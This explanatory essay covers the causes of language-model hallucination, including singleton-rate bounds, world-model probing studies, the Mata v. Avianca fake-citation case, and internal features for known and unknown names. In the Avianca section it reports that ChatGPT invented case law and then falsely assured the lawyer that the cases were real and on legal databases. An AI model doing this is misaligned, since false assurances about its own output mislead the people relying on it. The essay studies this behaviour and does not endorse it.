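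DeepSeek-V3 had also been through post-training, which often damages calibration, so the theorem does not directly apply to its three wrong dates. The theorem explains why a model already tends to make up such facts when post-training begins. Kalai and colleagues argue separately that the tendency survives because most tests of finished models give no credit for "I don't know". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two by experiment.

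### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can list every plausible error about the world, so err_iiv is hard to measure for a real model. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive another lower bound from something that can be counted.

A singleton is a question that exactly one training example answers. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If the data contained 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them were each the only mention of a person's birthday, the rate would be 20%. A pretrained model should then give a wrong date for at least about 20% of birthday questions, assuming the questions have the same mix of famous and obscure people as the data.

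The reasoning rests on a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has recorded 1,000 animals, and 200 of them belong to species recorded only once. The Good-Turing method estimates a 20% chance that the next animal will belong to a new species. Likewise, about 20% of further birthday questions would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, and a model that names a date for them will almost always be wrong.

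In this argument, the errors fall on facts that appear nowhere in the training data, and the singletons provide an estimate of how common those facts are. This does not imply that models forget whatever they have seen only once. A model may well have memorised a birthday from a single obituary.

The full result also has correction terms. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

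where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the floor is about 18% for 100 million examples but less than 8% for one million. The round figure of 20% is thus a fair summary only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this floor, so a much higher one is impossible.

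Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, which left out questions and abstentions. Their example is a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is useful when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a program generates whole sentences of this kind, nearly all of them will be false, however natural they sound. If half of such posts appeared exactly once in the training data, as Kalai and Vempala suppose, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes.

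Collecting more text may not help much, because in many natural collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their training data, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

The lower bound on spelling errors is small because spelling follows patterns. A model that has seen enough English can recognize that "Greatings" is wrong without having seen that particular mistake, so err_iiv is low. Arithmetic is similar, since a rule determines whether 572 is smaller than 120,523. No rule determines capital cities or publication dates. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of *The Shining*, which could as easily have come out in some year other than 1977. But models rarely get capitals wrong, because most capitals appear many times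 in the training data. Their singleton rate is therefore close to zero, and so is the lower bound on errors.

Invented references have been among chatbots' most notorious errors, even though titles of books and articles should escape this problem for the same reason. Researchers list their papers on web pages, in CVs and in indexes, so few titles appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues attribute invented references to a different cause, which is that the model represents its subject badly. A neural network stores titles less reliably than an ordinary database built from the same text.

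A trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two, illustrates this cause. Suppose it has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The last two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and it must be wrong at least half the time. Counting letters is a more recent case. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Its tokens, such as "EEP", hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and found the one D.

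The claim that AI systems predict without modelling fits these last errors fairly well. A trigram model cannot represent who lost what, and a better model avoids the mistake. Invented birthdays are different because even a perfect model of the world's patterns would not reveal a stranger's date of birth.

### Tests of the singleton prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction first on bigram models, very simple language models that choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. They turned film records into lists of six items: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. A bigram model trained on these lists can combine one film's cast with another film's director. Each model learned from 10,000 records and generated 10,000 of its own. The researchers varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how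 often records were repeated in the training data. As the singleton rate rose, the share of generated records that were false rose almost in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

This supports the link between singletons and errors, but the error rate was only about half what the rule of thumb suggests. The result is consistent with the theorem, because the miscalibration term reduces the lower bound on errors, and miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. But it shows that the rule can be far off when calibration is poor. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably between models, and they treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect.

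They then trained four small models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again made fewer false statements when the singleton rate was lower. The researchers also tried to reduce errors by deliberately making the models miscalibrated. In one run with the smaller T5 model, at a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each in the last part of training, and false statements fell by roughly 40%.

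Part of that gain may come from a change in which facts the model states. Miao and Kearns counted false statements in text that the model generated freely, and repetition makes a model more likely to bring up the facts it has seen most often. When they asked for particular facts, the error rate stayed about the same after the repetition, whereas under ordinary training it continued to fall slowly. Repetition would therefore do little for a user who asks about a stranger's birthday. For the GPT-2 models, repetition at the start of training reduced false statements by 8% to 10%, but repetition late in training made them more common. Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the experiments tested, reviewed the paper.

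Miscalibration can also lead to more false statements. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) repeats the film experiment with differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model. This training made the models less calibrated and increased their false statements.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, they prove that a model with some innovation will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that a model with none will not. This helps explain why the direction of miscalibration matters. Repeating known facts can reduce errors because it moves probability away from new statements, while miscalibration that moves probability towards new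 statements can increase them. Das and Srivastava also show that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination while innovation continues.

These proofs assume, among other things, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers, but it fails when a model can work out a new fact from others, such as a birthday from a report that someone turned 40 last Tuesday. The theory therefore gives no minimum error rate for mathematics or any other subject where reasoning can supply the answer.

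Studies of larger models also find more errors on rare facts. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that models gave fewer false answers, on average, to questions whose wording was common in their pretraining data. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports that models asked to name a paper's authors made fewer errors when the paper had more citations, across several models and disciplines. The researchers checked that papers with more citations also tend to have more web search results and titles that occur more often in a large text collection.

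The singleton theory does not fully account for these results. According to *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of computer science papers almost word for word only when the papers had more than about 1,000 citations. But a paper with 100 citations must also appear many times in the training text, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear more than once. The network's limited memory is a likelier cause, though the bibliographic study's instructions also left the model no way to answer "I don't know".

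### Whether invented facts are inevitable

The theorem's lower limit on errors is derived only from the probabilities of whole texts, and any such set of probabilities can be rewritten as probabilities for each next word. A system that composed complete sentences at once would therefore have the same limit if its developers fitted it to the same data. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues disagree with critics who say models invent facts because they produce one word at a time. On the critics' account, a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with a date, whether or not it has one. Kalai and colleagues do not consider this the basic cause, but they accept that a particular design can add errors of its own.

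They also deny that hallucination is an inherent defect of language models. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions from a stored list, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but few people would find it useful.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a published rebuttal, attributes these errors to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. It argues that a transformer has no access to the world and so cannot detect when its statements lack support. On this view, the model does not choose to guess, and better incentives would change its behaviour only on the surface. The rebuttal is right that no incentive can supply a missing birthday, but a model could abstain without knowing the birthday. To do so, it would need some internal difference between familiar and unfamiliar names,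 and experiments can test whether models have one.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) try to prove the claim in their title using diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor developed to compare infinite sets. They number every language model at every stage of its training, and every possible question. They then define the "correct" answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 says, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 says, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

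The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on birthdays. Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers to contradict the models, and they give no reason to think real facts behave this way. They also allow only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever an answer exists. By that definition the program with the calculator hallucinates constantly, which is why the two papers can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other. Infinitely many errors can also be extremely rare in practice, for example if they all occur on questions longer than anyone would type. A 2025 reply makes this point in its title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

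Another line of theory concerns what a model must give up to avoid false statements. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study an idealised learner that sees only valid examples from an unknown infinite set, which is one of a list of candidates. They prove that some method always reaches a point, after a finite number of examples, where everything it generates is new and valid. Their method does this by becoming more and more cautious, and it may end up generating only a small part of what is valid.

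For example, suppose the candidates are the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the examples so far are 12, 24 and 36. The learner can safely generate 48, which belongs to every candidate that fits the examples. But if it generates only such numbers and the true set is the multiples of 6, it leaves out 18 and 30. If it generates 18 and the true set is the multiples of 12, it makes an error.

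More examples would soon settle that case, but *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that they do not settle most collections of candidates. No learner in a broad class that includes next-word predictors is guaranteed to end up able to generate every valid statement and nothing else. A model can avoid errors by producing only "I am a language model", but one that covers the whole range of valid statements must sometimes be wrong. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extends the result to every definition of this breadth used in earlier work.

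The conflict is milder under weaker definitions of coverage. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) shows that a learner can avoid errors in the long run and still cover a positive fraction of the valid statements. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) continues the study of how large a share it can cover, and how evenly. None of these theorems gives an error rate, because under them a learner is invalid if it could produce even one false statement, however improbable.

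Kalavasis and colleagues also found that a learner can achieve both validity and full breadth, for any countable list of candidates, if it sees invalid statements, marked as such, as well as valid ones. Pretraining doesn't supply marked invalid statements, but the researchers suggest that feedback in post-training could.

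## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: whether good predictors model the world

A street map is a better test of what a model represents than invented birthdays, which provide little evidence. A learner given enough taxi routes could work out which streets exist, and researchers can compare the result with the real map.

Researchers disagree about what such a test should find. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of text cannot learn what the text means. A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and others called language models "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts that machines can learn models of the world but doubts that predicting the next word is enough. In 2022 he proposed a system with a separate component that predicts the consequences of actions in abstract terms, without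 generating every word or pixel.

Other researchers have looked for models of the world inside trained networks. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ask whether a network relies on "surface statistics", meaning a long list of correlations, or on a representation of the process that produced the data. They and several later teams report that networks trained only to predict can form such representations, though these are often incomplete.

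### The street map implied by a taxi model

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built their data from taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They computed the routes instead of using recorded ones, and wrote each as a line of text giving the start, the destination and a series of moves such as "N" or "SW". They then trained transformers to predict the next move, without giving them the map. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and another on routes that wandered at random.

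The models did very well on the usual tests. Almost every predicted move followed a real street, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. But legal moves can be weak evidence that a model has learned the underlying map. The researchers give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

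The researchers therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. The random-route model treated such pairs consistently only half the time, the shortest-route model 10% of the time, and the model trained with traffic 5% of the time.

To draw the map implied by a model's routes, the researchers had the model produce routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. A program started with the real intersections and no streets, then followed each route move by move. Where a real street ran in the stated direction, the program added it. Where there was none, it invented one, choosing the nearby endpoint that let the route continue correctly for longest. The rules allowed only one street in each direction from an intersection and limited each street's length.

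Even the map built from the random-route model's routes looked little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled "north-west" ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross the streets in between. As a control, the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes could not explain the impossible streets.

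The researchers also forced detours. At each move, there was a set probability that they would replace the model's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
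| Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, only about a third of such routes would contain a detour. The shortest-route model's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to ruin a route.

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, a plain-language account of the study, describes all the navigation models as failing when they met detours. This overstates the failure of the random-route model, which still completed 74% of its routes when three quarters of its moves could be replaced, and 51% when the replacement was always the legal move the model had ranked lowest. Vafa suggests in the same article that random data help because they show a wider range of possible steps, including bad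 ones. A model trained only on efficient routes has few examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn.

### Reading a board position from inside a network

These tests examine only a model's outputs, so they cannot distinguish a model with no map from one that has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. Researchers had already used the board game Othello to develop ways to look inside a network. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps, so a single move can change many squares.

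Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The data listed only the squares played, with no board, colours or rules. The model's top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

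They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a particular fact from a network's internal activations, in this case whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The comparison is important because a flexible probe can learn to compute part of the answer itself.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers changed the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a white disc turned black, and checked whether the predicted moves now suited the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, so the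 network could not have been recalling similar positions from its training.

Later studies strengthened the case. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Once they allowed for this, they could recover the board with 99.6% accuracy using a much simpler probe, and flip a disc by adding a single vector to the activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), such representations appear even in single-layer transformers.

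The board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that it uses shortcuts when few squares are empty, although edits to the board still changed its late-game moves.

Training data also made a large difference. Vafa and colleagues applied their consistency test to two of the Othello models. The one trained on random games scored 98%, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal even when the researchers forced some of its moves. The one trained on championship games scored 0%, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when they replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones. The championship collection held only about 140,000 games, so lack of data may have contributed to the poor results as much as lack of variety.

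### A map inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) applied probes and interventions to the random-route taxi model and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, that the taxi was there. For 89% of legal moves, they could also predict the next intersection, even at intersections they had not used to train the probes.

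The researchers tested whether the model used this map by choosing two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. The taxi was at one, and they edited the model's activations to represent it at the other. The model then chose the correct move for the new position in 93% of 200 trials. It did so in 8% of trials when the edit used random intersections, and never without an edit.

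The impossible streets came mainly from the model losing track of its position. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current position weakens, the signal for another intersection can interfere, and the model may choose a move that is legal only at that other intersection. The problem was worst on routes unlike those in training. In the map reconstruction, destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with nine in the training data.

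Beckmann and colleagues found support for this explanation when they strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of routes with no illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%, but more than a quarter of those routes still failed. The network's shape also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the taxi task from using more layers.

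The finding does not extend to the other two taxi models. By the same measure, only 12.7% of intersections were reliably identifiable in the shortest-route model, and 17.1% in the one trained with traffic. Both models had an internal signal for the direction of the destination, and interventions showed that they used it. This signal and a poor map were apparently enough to find the shortest route 97% of the time, as long as nothing forced the taxi off it.

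### Depth inside an image generator

Image generators can also represent something they were never shown. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) studied the first version of Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures had no depth information. They trained probes to pick out the main object in a generated picture and estimate how far away each part of the scene was.

The probes' outline of the main object scored 0.85 on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap, compared with at most 0.30 for an untrained network. The probes could already detect the outline at the second of 15 denoising steps, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. The outlines and depths used as correct answers in these tests were estimates from two other programs, not exact measurements.

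The researchers edited the activations so that the probe placed the object somewhere else, but kept the written request and starting noise the same. The object in the new picture tended to move to match. Its median overlap with the intended outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture. Editing the depth representation reduced the mismatch with the intended depths from 1.02 to 0.63. The generator therefore uses a representation of the scene's layout, although the edits only partly controlled the result.

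This evidence concerns the rough layout of a scene, which is much less detailed than the anatomy of a hand. Chen and colleagues also removed visibly distorted pictures, about 10% of the total, because the other programs could not label them reliably. Their results therefore do not show what the network represents when it draws a sixth finger. They found stronger depth signals in the attention layers than in the convolutional layers, which fits the limits of small local windows described earlier.

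### Orbits without a law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also solves problems that Kepler's ellipses cannot.

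In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian mechanics that explain them. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an r² above 0.9999.

They then applied a test they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to fill gaps in its data in one way instead of another. The probe gives a model a little training on a new task and examines its answers, not its activations. If the model has learned Newton's mechanics, its answers should depend on the masses, relative positions and velocities that make up the "state" of the system.

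The test has three steps:

1. Make many small, artificial sets of data in which the answer depends only on the state.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each set.
3. Compare the copies' answers to new questions.

When the possible states and answers are limited, as in Othello, the researchers calculate two scores:

- respecting state = the chance of the same answer when two inputs have the same state
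- distinguishing state = 1 − the chance of the same answer when two inputs have different states

Both scores are needed, because a model that always gave the same answer would get a perfect score on the first. For orbits, where the answers are continuous, the researchers compared the transformer with a predictor that received the true state. The transformer did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

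The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational forces. In one experiment, they supplied 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and the model predicted the rest poorly. In another, they fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. When a simple predictor received the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

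These strange formulas show that the model's predictions followed neither Newton's law nor any other single law that the search could find. They are not necessarily rules that the model applies, since such a search will return a formula even for erratic predictions.

A model can score poorly on this test and still have learned something, as the Othello results show. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards fell from 0.84 before training on games to 0.62 after, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Yet the trained model was much better at learning new facts about the board. After fine-tuning, it identified which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a model that started from scratch.

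In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the orbit model's failure partly to its input. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not calculate gravity.

Liu and colleagues gave new transformers ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With 100 past positions to work from, the network encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (r² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it encoded the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. The two-position result is not surprising. Over a short time step,

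next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

so the only thing left to learn is the acceleration, which gravity determines. The network with 100 positions made more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. These experiments used simpler data than the original study, with one planet and a single time step, and relied on probes without interventions.

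### Physics in generated videos

Video generators raise the same question. As *PhysQ2QBench* (2026) points out, a falling ball can look convincing even if it accelerates at the wrong rate. A ball dropped from rest should fall three times as far in its second half-second as in its first, whatever the scale of the picture. Ratios like this let researchers check a video against a physical law without filming a real ball. Physics-IQ, a test from 2025, compared generated videos with real footage. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) objects that the test's scores depend on the quality of that footage and on how well the two videos line up.

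In recent tests, realistic-looking AI videos often got the physics wrong. *Principia* (2026) tested six generators on eight physical principles, and none scored above 0.42, although they scored around 0.8 on standard tests of visual quality. Larger networks were no more consistent. *CRONOS* (2026) found that open generators could keep objects and backgrounds stable but still fail to show an object falling correctly. Their video quality also changed substantially when the researchers altered the scene or the viewpoint, although neither change should affect the physics.

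The best commercial systems do better: in *PhysQ2QBench*, two of them averaged 3.41 out of 5 on a basic level of visible physical behaviour, compared with 2.53 for six open models. All these tests judge only the finished videos, so, as with the taxi model, they cannot show whether a generator lacks a representation of the physics or has one that it uses unreliably.

### How a partial model makes convincing errors

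The claim that such systems have no model of what they produce is false for the Othello network, the random-route taxi network and Stable Diffusion. In each case, editing an internal representation changed the output in the expected way. "Partial and uneven" is a better description, which also fits the shortest-route taxi models, since they tracked direction but had a poor map. Even the random-route network's accurate map would not meet Marcus's requirement that a world model be stable, because the network sometimes loses track of the current position.

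None of this refutes Bender and Koller's argument, which is about the meaning of language. The orbit and shortest-route models give some support to LeCun's doubts, because they learned to predict very well without learning the law or the full map.

Training on next steps does little to make a model distinguish two situations that allow the same next steps. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to draw the board, the drawings often had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the right set of moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network has similar representations for intersections with the same available turns. When the network confuses two of these intersections, its next turn usually still follows a real street. It may then recover, or it may go wrong several moves later, and someone checking one turn at a time would not notice a problem until then.

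An image generator might produce a sixth finger in a similar way, if it represents what usually appears next to a finger better than it represents the whole hand. None of these studies tested that.

There is some evidence that general language models have the same weakness. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about how three people were seated, and it solved every one whose clues allowed only one arrangement. They then gave it pairs of clue sets that were worded differently but allowed the same arrangements, and asked whether a further clue could be true. It treated both sets alike in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, and some of the inconsistency may have come from random variation in its answers.

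## Invented court cases: whether a chatbot can tell that it is guessing

The Othello and taxi networks represent something outside themselves, such as a board or a street map. But to avoid making things up, a chatbot needs an internal sign of whether it has a fact or is only guessing. In a 2023 New York lawsuit, a lawyer tried to find out which it was doing by asking the chatbot.

### Mata v. Avianca

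Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year time limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz wanted earlier cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of "super search engine".

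Judge P. Kevin Castel found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point, and that it did so without citing any cases. When Schwartz then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, it made them up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of these cases. The judge could not find several of them either, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts, again without mentioning ChatGPT. They later admitted that ChatGPT had invented six of the decisions.

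Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether one of the six cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that the cases were on the commercial legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

It is unclear whether these assurances misled anyone. In May, Schwartz swore that ChatGPT's replies had included assurances of its reliability, which suggested he had asked before filing the cases. In June, he said he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. Castel treated the changed story as evidence of bad faith.

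The judge imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel faulted the lawyers for not checking the cases and for standing by them after both their opponents and the court failed to find them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool.

### Why citations are easy to invent

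ChatGPT gave *Varghese* the citation 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). This refers to page 1339 in volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, and to a 2019 decision by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Legal writing contains many citations in this form, so a language model can learn the pattern very well. But a decision's page number depends on which decisions the publisher printed before it, not on anything about the lawsuit. Unless the citation appears in the training text, the model can only guess the number.

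Citations also lack the check digit that exposes most mistyped bank card numbers, so an invented citation can easily lead to a real page. The page given for *Varghese* belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, and the docket number given for *Varghese* belongs to a suit against the US Attorney General. Castel found that two other fake federal decisions, *Miller* and *Petersen*, also had the numbers of unrelated cases.

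Some details in the fake *Varghese* opinion were real. The three judges it named were all serving on federal appeals courts, although one belonged to a different circuit. The opinion cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as 516 F.3d 1237, and a real Supreme Court case of that name is at 516 U.S. 217. It also cited a bankruptcy case at 330 B.R. 466, and a real case of the same name is at 330 F.3d 111. In both citations, ChatGPT gave the right name and volume number but the wrong series and page. Two such matches are unlikely to be luck, so the model had probably retained part of each citation and filled in the rest.

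The invented opinions were convincing in small parts but, like many six-fingered hands, impossible as a whole. *Varghese* starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline had kept him off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". *Petersen* cites itself as a precedent.

The wording of Schwartz's requests may have contributed, because he asked only for cases that supported his side, and there may have been none.

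### How many courts have found invented material

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or implied, that someone had relied on made-up material. Most entries concern fake citations. Charlotin also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, but he does not try to track every fake citation.

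The database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). In October, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, examined the 587 US entries involving lawyers and found that only 116 recorded a professional sanction.

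The number of new cases appears to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far for the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. The latest figures may still rise, because he continues to add older decisions. His total was 2,184 on 10 October and grew by 150 over about six weeks, and at least 33 of those additions must date from before the fourth quarter.

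The database cannot show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text that no court questioned. Three legal scholars tried to measure the rate directly using millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in "invalid" case citations, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). They suggest this may be partly because people are bad at citing cases too. Access to real documents does not remove the problem. Legal research tools with built-in search hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*.

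### Internal features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside two of Google's small Gemma 2 models for a difference between familiar and unfamiliar names. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the names in between.

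They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. The same features worked for all four subjects. For example, the main "known" feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the main "unknown" feature to a non-existent "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" features were also more active on titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

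To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened them artificially, which is known as steering. They asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. With the "unknown" feature strengthened, it declined to answer nearly all of them, and even declined a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers altered the weights so that the network could no longer express this feature, refusals became much rarer.

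Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect, reducing refusals only slightly overall. In one example, though, the model declined to discuss a non-existent player called Wilson Brown until the researchers strengthened this feature, and then it invented details about him. The researchers found similar but weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The features seem to work partly by controlling how the network looks up facts. Parts of the network normally attend to a name and retrieve information connected with it. These parts attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them attend less to known names too.

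Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, before any training in how to decline. Pretraining had already produced the distinction, and later training apparently made use of it. This weakens the argument in *Incentives or Ontology?* that a transformer cannot detect when its statements lack support. Even without access to the outside world, these models could often detect that a name was unfamiliar.

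### Familiar names and missing facts

In 2025, researchers traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognise the name, and in the chat format it apologised and declined to answer. When they removed the chat format and had it continue a sentence about Batkin, it wrote that he played pickleball.

The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that were active by default whenever the text was formatted as a conversation with the chatbot, so declining to answer was this model's default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. Recognising a name could switch the default off. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model answered "Basketball".

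Steering experiments supported this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made its answer hesitant. But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not stop it from answering about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong to have any effect, so the mechanism is probably only part of what decides whether the model answers.

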